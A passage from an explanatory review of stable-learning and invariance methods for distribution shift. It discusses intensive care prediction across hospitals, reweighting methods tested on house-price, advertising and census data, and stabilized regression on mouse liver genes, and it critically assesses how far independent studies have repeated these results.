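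Londschien and colleagues take this as a sign that the method tolerates some violations. It also makes the causal explanation less certain, because a penalty that helps with almost any grouping may be doing something other than removing unstable relations. Treating patients as environments, for example, can only give a mild penalty. The mean of n noisy residuals is rarely zero, even when the true mean is zero, so a large γ partly penalizes noise. Londschien showed that with equal groups of n independent records, no γ acts more strongly than γ = n. The later Boston database has about seven lactate records per patient, so even γ = 1,000 would act roughly like γ = 7.

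### Three regimes

Hospitals can often collect some data of their own before using a model. Londschien and colleagues therefore compared three approaches as the number of local patients grew:

- With very few local patients, it is best to use the outside model unchanged.
- With more, it is best to refit the outside model to the local data.
- With many, it is best to train on local data alone.

To refit a linear model, they minimized the total squared error on local patients plus α times the squared distance between the new and outside coefficients, so the outside data matter less as local data accumulate. For example, suppose a model has one feature with variance 1, the outside coefficient is 0.5, and local least squares gives 0.2. With α = 100, the refitted coefficient is 0.35 for 100 local patients and 0.23 for 900. For boosted trees, refitting keeps the rules that divide patients into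 groups and moves each group's output value part of the way towards the value that best fits the local patients.

For the core databases other than Salzburg, a purely local model needed about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the hospital and the task, to predict as well as the unchanged outside model. The first regime therefore ends at or before that number, and before it if refitting already helps by then. The third regime, in which the outside data added nothing, began at around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. Some of these upper figures are extrapolations, because the Amsterdam and earlier Boston databases, for example, each have fewer than 10,000 patients with usable lactate data.

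Outside data were less useful in Salzburg and the three very different databases. For lactate and creatinine at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. The average logarithm of creatinine there is −0.38, compared with 0.05 to 0.27 in the other eight databases, so a model trained mostly on adults starts from too high a level. For such a hospital, collecting data on a few hundred of its own patients is likely to help much more than finding the best γ.

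### House prices, advertisements and incomes

Researchers have tested stable learning on smaller and more varied datasets. In each case they trained on one environment and tested on others.

| Data | Training environment | Test environments | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in King County, US | Houses built 1900–1919 | Later building periods, up to 2015 | Shen and colleagues; Yu and colleagues; *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* |
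| Reactions to advertisements on WeChat | Users aged 20–29 | Older age groups | Shen and colleagues |
| Income above or below $50,000 | White women | Nine other combinations of race and sex | Yu and colleagues; *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* |
| Colored MNIST | Colour matches the digit's label 75% of the time | Colour matches 50%, 30% or 10% of the time | *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* |
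| Five US census tasks | Alabama or South Carolina | The rest of the country, state by state | *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* |

Shen and colleagues found that SRDO predicted house prices with a lower average error than least squares and four variants of the lasso, and that its error varied less between periods. SRDO did about as well as the others on houses built before 1940 and better on newer ones. Its gain on the WeChat data was moderate, which they attribute to weaker correlations between the features. Yu and colleagues found that SVI predicted house prices best in four of the five later periods, and that its lead grew for newer houses. For income, the methods differed little when the test group was women. All of them did worse on men, but SVI's accuracy fell least.

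Sample weight averaging lowered the error of existing reweighting methods in most of the house-price tests and in all five census tasks. This result compares reweighting with and without averaging, so it doesn't show that reweighting beats ordinary regression in those tasks. The papers present their real-data results mainly as charts, which show which method did better but make it hard to judge how much it improved average error or spread.

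The environments in the house-price test also don't represent a changing market, because all the houses in the dataset sold within a year of one another. Shen and colleagues included the year of construction among the features, and its values in the later periods never occur in the training data. If a model's coefficient for year of construction is wrong by $1,000 per year, it can distort the predicted price difference between two houses in the training data by at most $19,000, but between a house built in 1910 and one built in 2010 by $100,000. Stable learning assumes that new environments contain the same range of feature values as the training data, so its theory can't explain a gain in the later periods.

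In the income test, the training data contain only women, so no method could learn from them whether men with the same education and occupation earn more. If men do earn more, the shift is not a covariate shift in those features. The census tasks are closer to ordinary use, because an analyst might fit a model in one state and apply it in another.

None of the three papers compared its method with an invariance method. The tests provided only one training environment, but the papers could easily have created a second from the house data, for example by adding the houses built between 1920 and 1939. They could also have tested EIIL and HRM, which don't need environment labels.

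### Genes in mouse livers

Pfister and colleagues used stabilized regression to look for genes that work together. Their data came from the livers of mice from 57 inbred strains. The mice had eaten either a low-fat or a high-fat diet, and these diets defined the two environments. The theory requires that gene activity not influence which environment a mouse belongs to, and it could not have done so here because researchers controlled the diets.

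In one analysis, the target was the level of a protein that helps to make cholesterol, and the features were the levels of thousands of other proteins in 315 samples. Pfister and colleagues ran two versions of their method:

1. Keep the 50 proteins that correlate most strongly with the target, and draw 5,000 random sets of at most six.
2. In the first version, apply stabilized regression as usual, testing for stability between the diets.
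3. In the second version, skip the stability test and favour sets that predict well under at least one diet.
4. Repeat both versions on random subsamples, and record how often each protein matters.

A protein that stands out only in the first version has a stable relation to the target. One that stands out only in the second predicts the target well under at least one diet, but the relation changes with diet. If a protein stands out in both, the data aren't enough to determine whether its relation is stable. Many of the proteins that passed a strict threshold belonged to the known cholesterol pathway or to a neighbouring one.

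Pfister and colleagues then checked seven known pathways. They took each gene in a pathway as the target and counted how many of the pathway's other genes a method found before making ten mistakes. With data on gene activity (measured as RNA), stabilized regression clearly beat its competitors on the genes for ribosomes, the cell's protein factories. It did at least as well as them in most other comparisons. Its advantage was smaller with protein data, where simply ranking genes by their correlation with the target often worked very well.

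This is useful evidence that the method finds related genes, but it doesn't test the claim about stability. Two genes can belong to the same pathway whether or not their relation changes with diet. A direct test would check the relations that the method identifies as stable in mice on a third diet.

### Repeats by other researchers

Most of this evidence comes from the people who developed the methods. Peter Bühlmann, who co-invented anchor regression, co-wrote both the intensive care study and the mouse study. Peng Cui co-wrote all three reweighting papers, so the repeated success on house prices comes from one research group using one dataset. Results from a large neural network for intensive care also support the finding that outside data are as useful as data from several thousand local patients, but several of the same researchers developed that network.

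The clearest result that separate groups have reached on real data is that IRM and REx did not improve on ordinary models on public tabular datasets. Nastl and Hardt reported this, and Reddy and colleagues later found the same. Londschien and colleagues also cite earlier work on intensive care data in which many methods designed to generalize to new hospitals barely beat simple baselines. The gains from anchor regression in intensive care and from stabilized regression in mice each appear to come from a single study.

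Other researchers have also reweighted patients, but for a somewhat different problem. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, consider a hospital with many records from before a change and a few from after it. Their method reweights the older patients to reduce the difference between the two periods, and trains a neural network to represent patients similarly in both. Because the method uses data from the new environment, the study does not replicate the SRDO or SVI results. Its setting is closer to the second regime in the intensive care study, in which a hospital combines a large outside dataset with a small one of its own.
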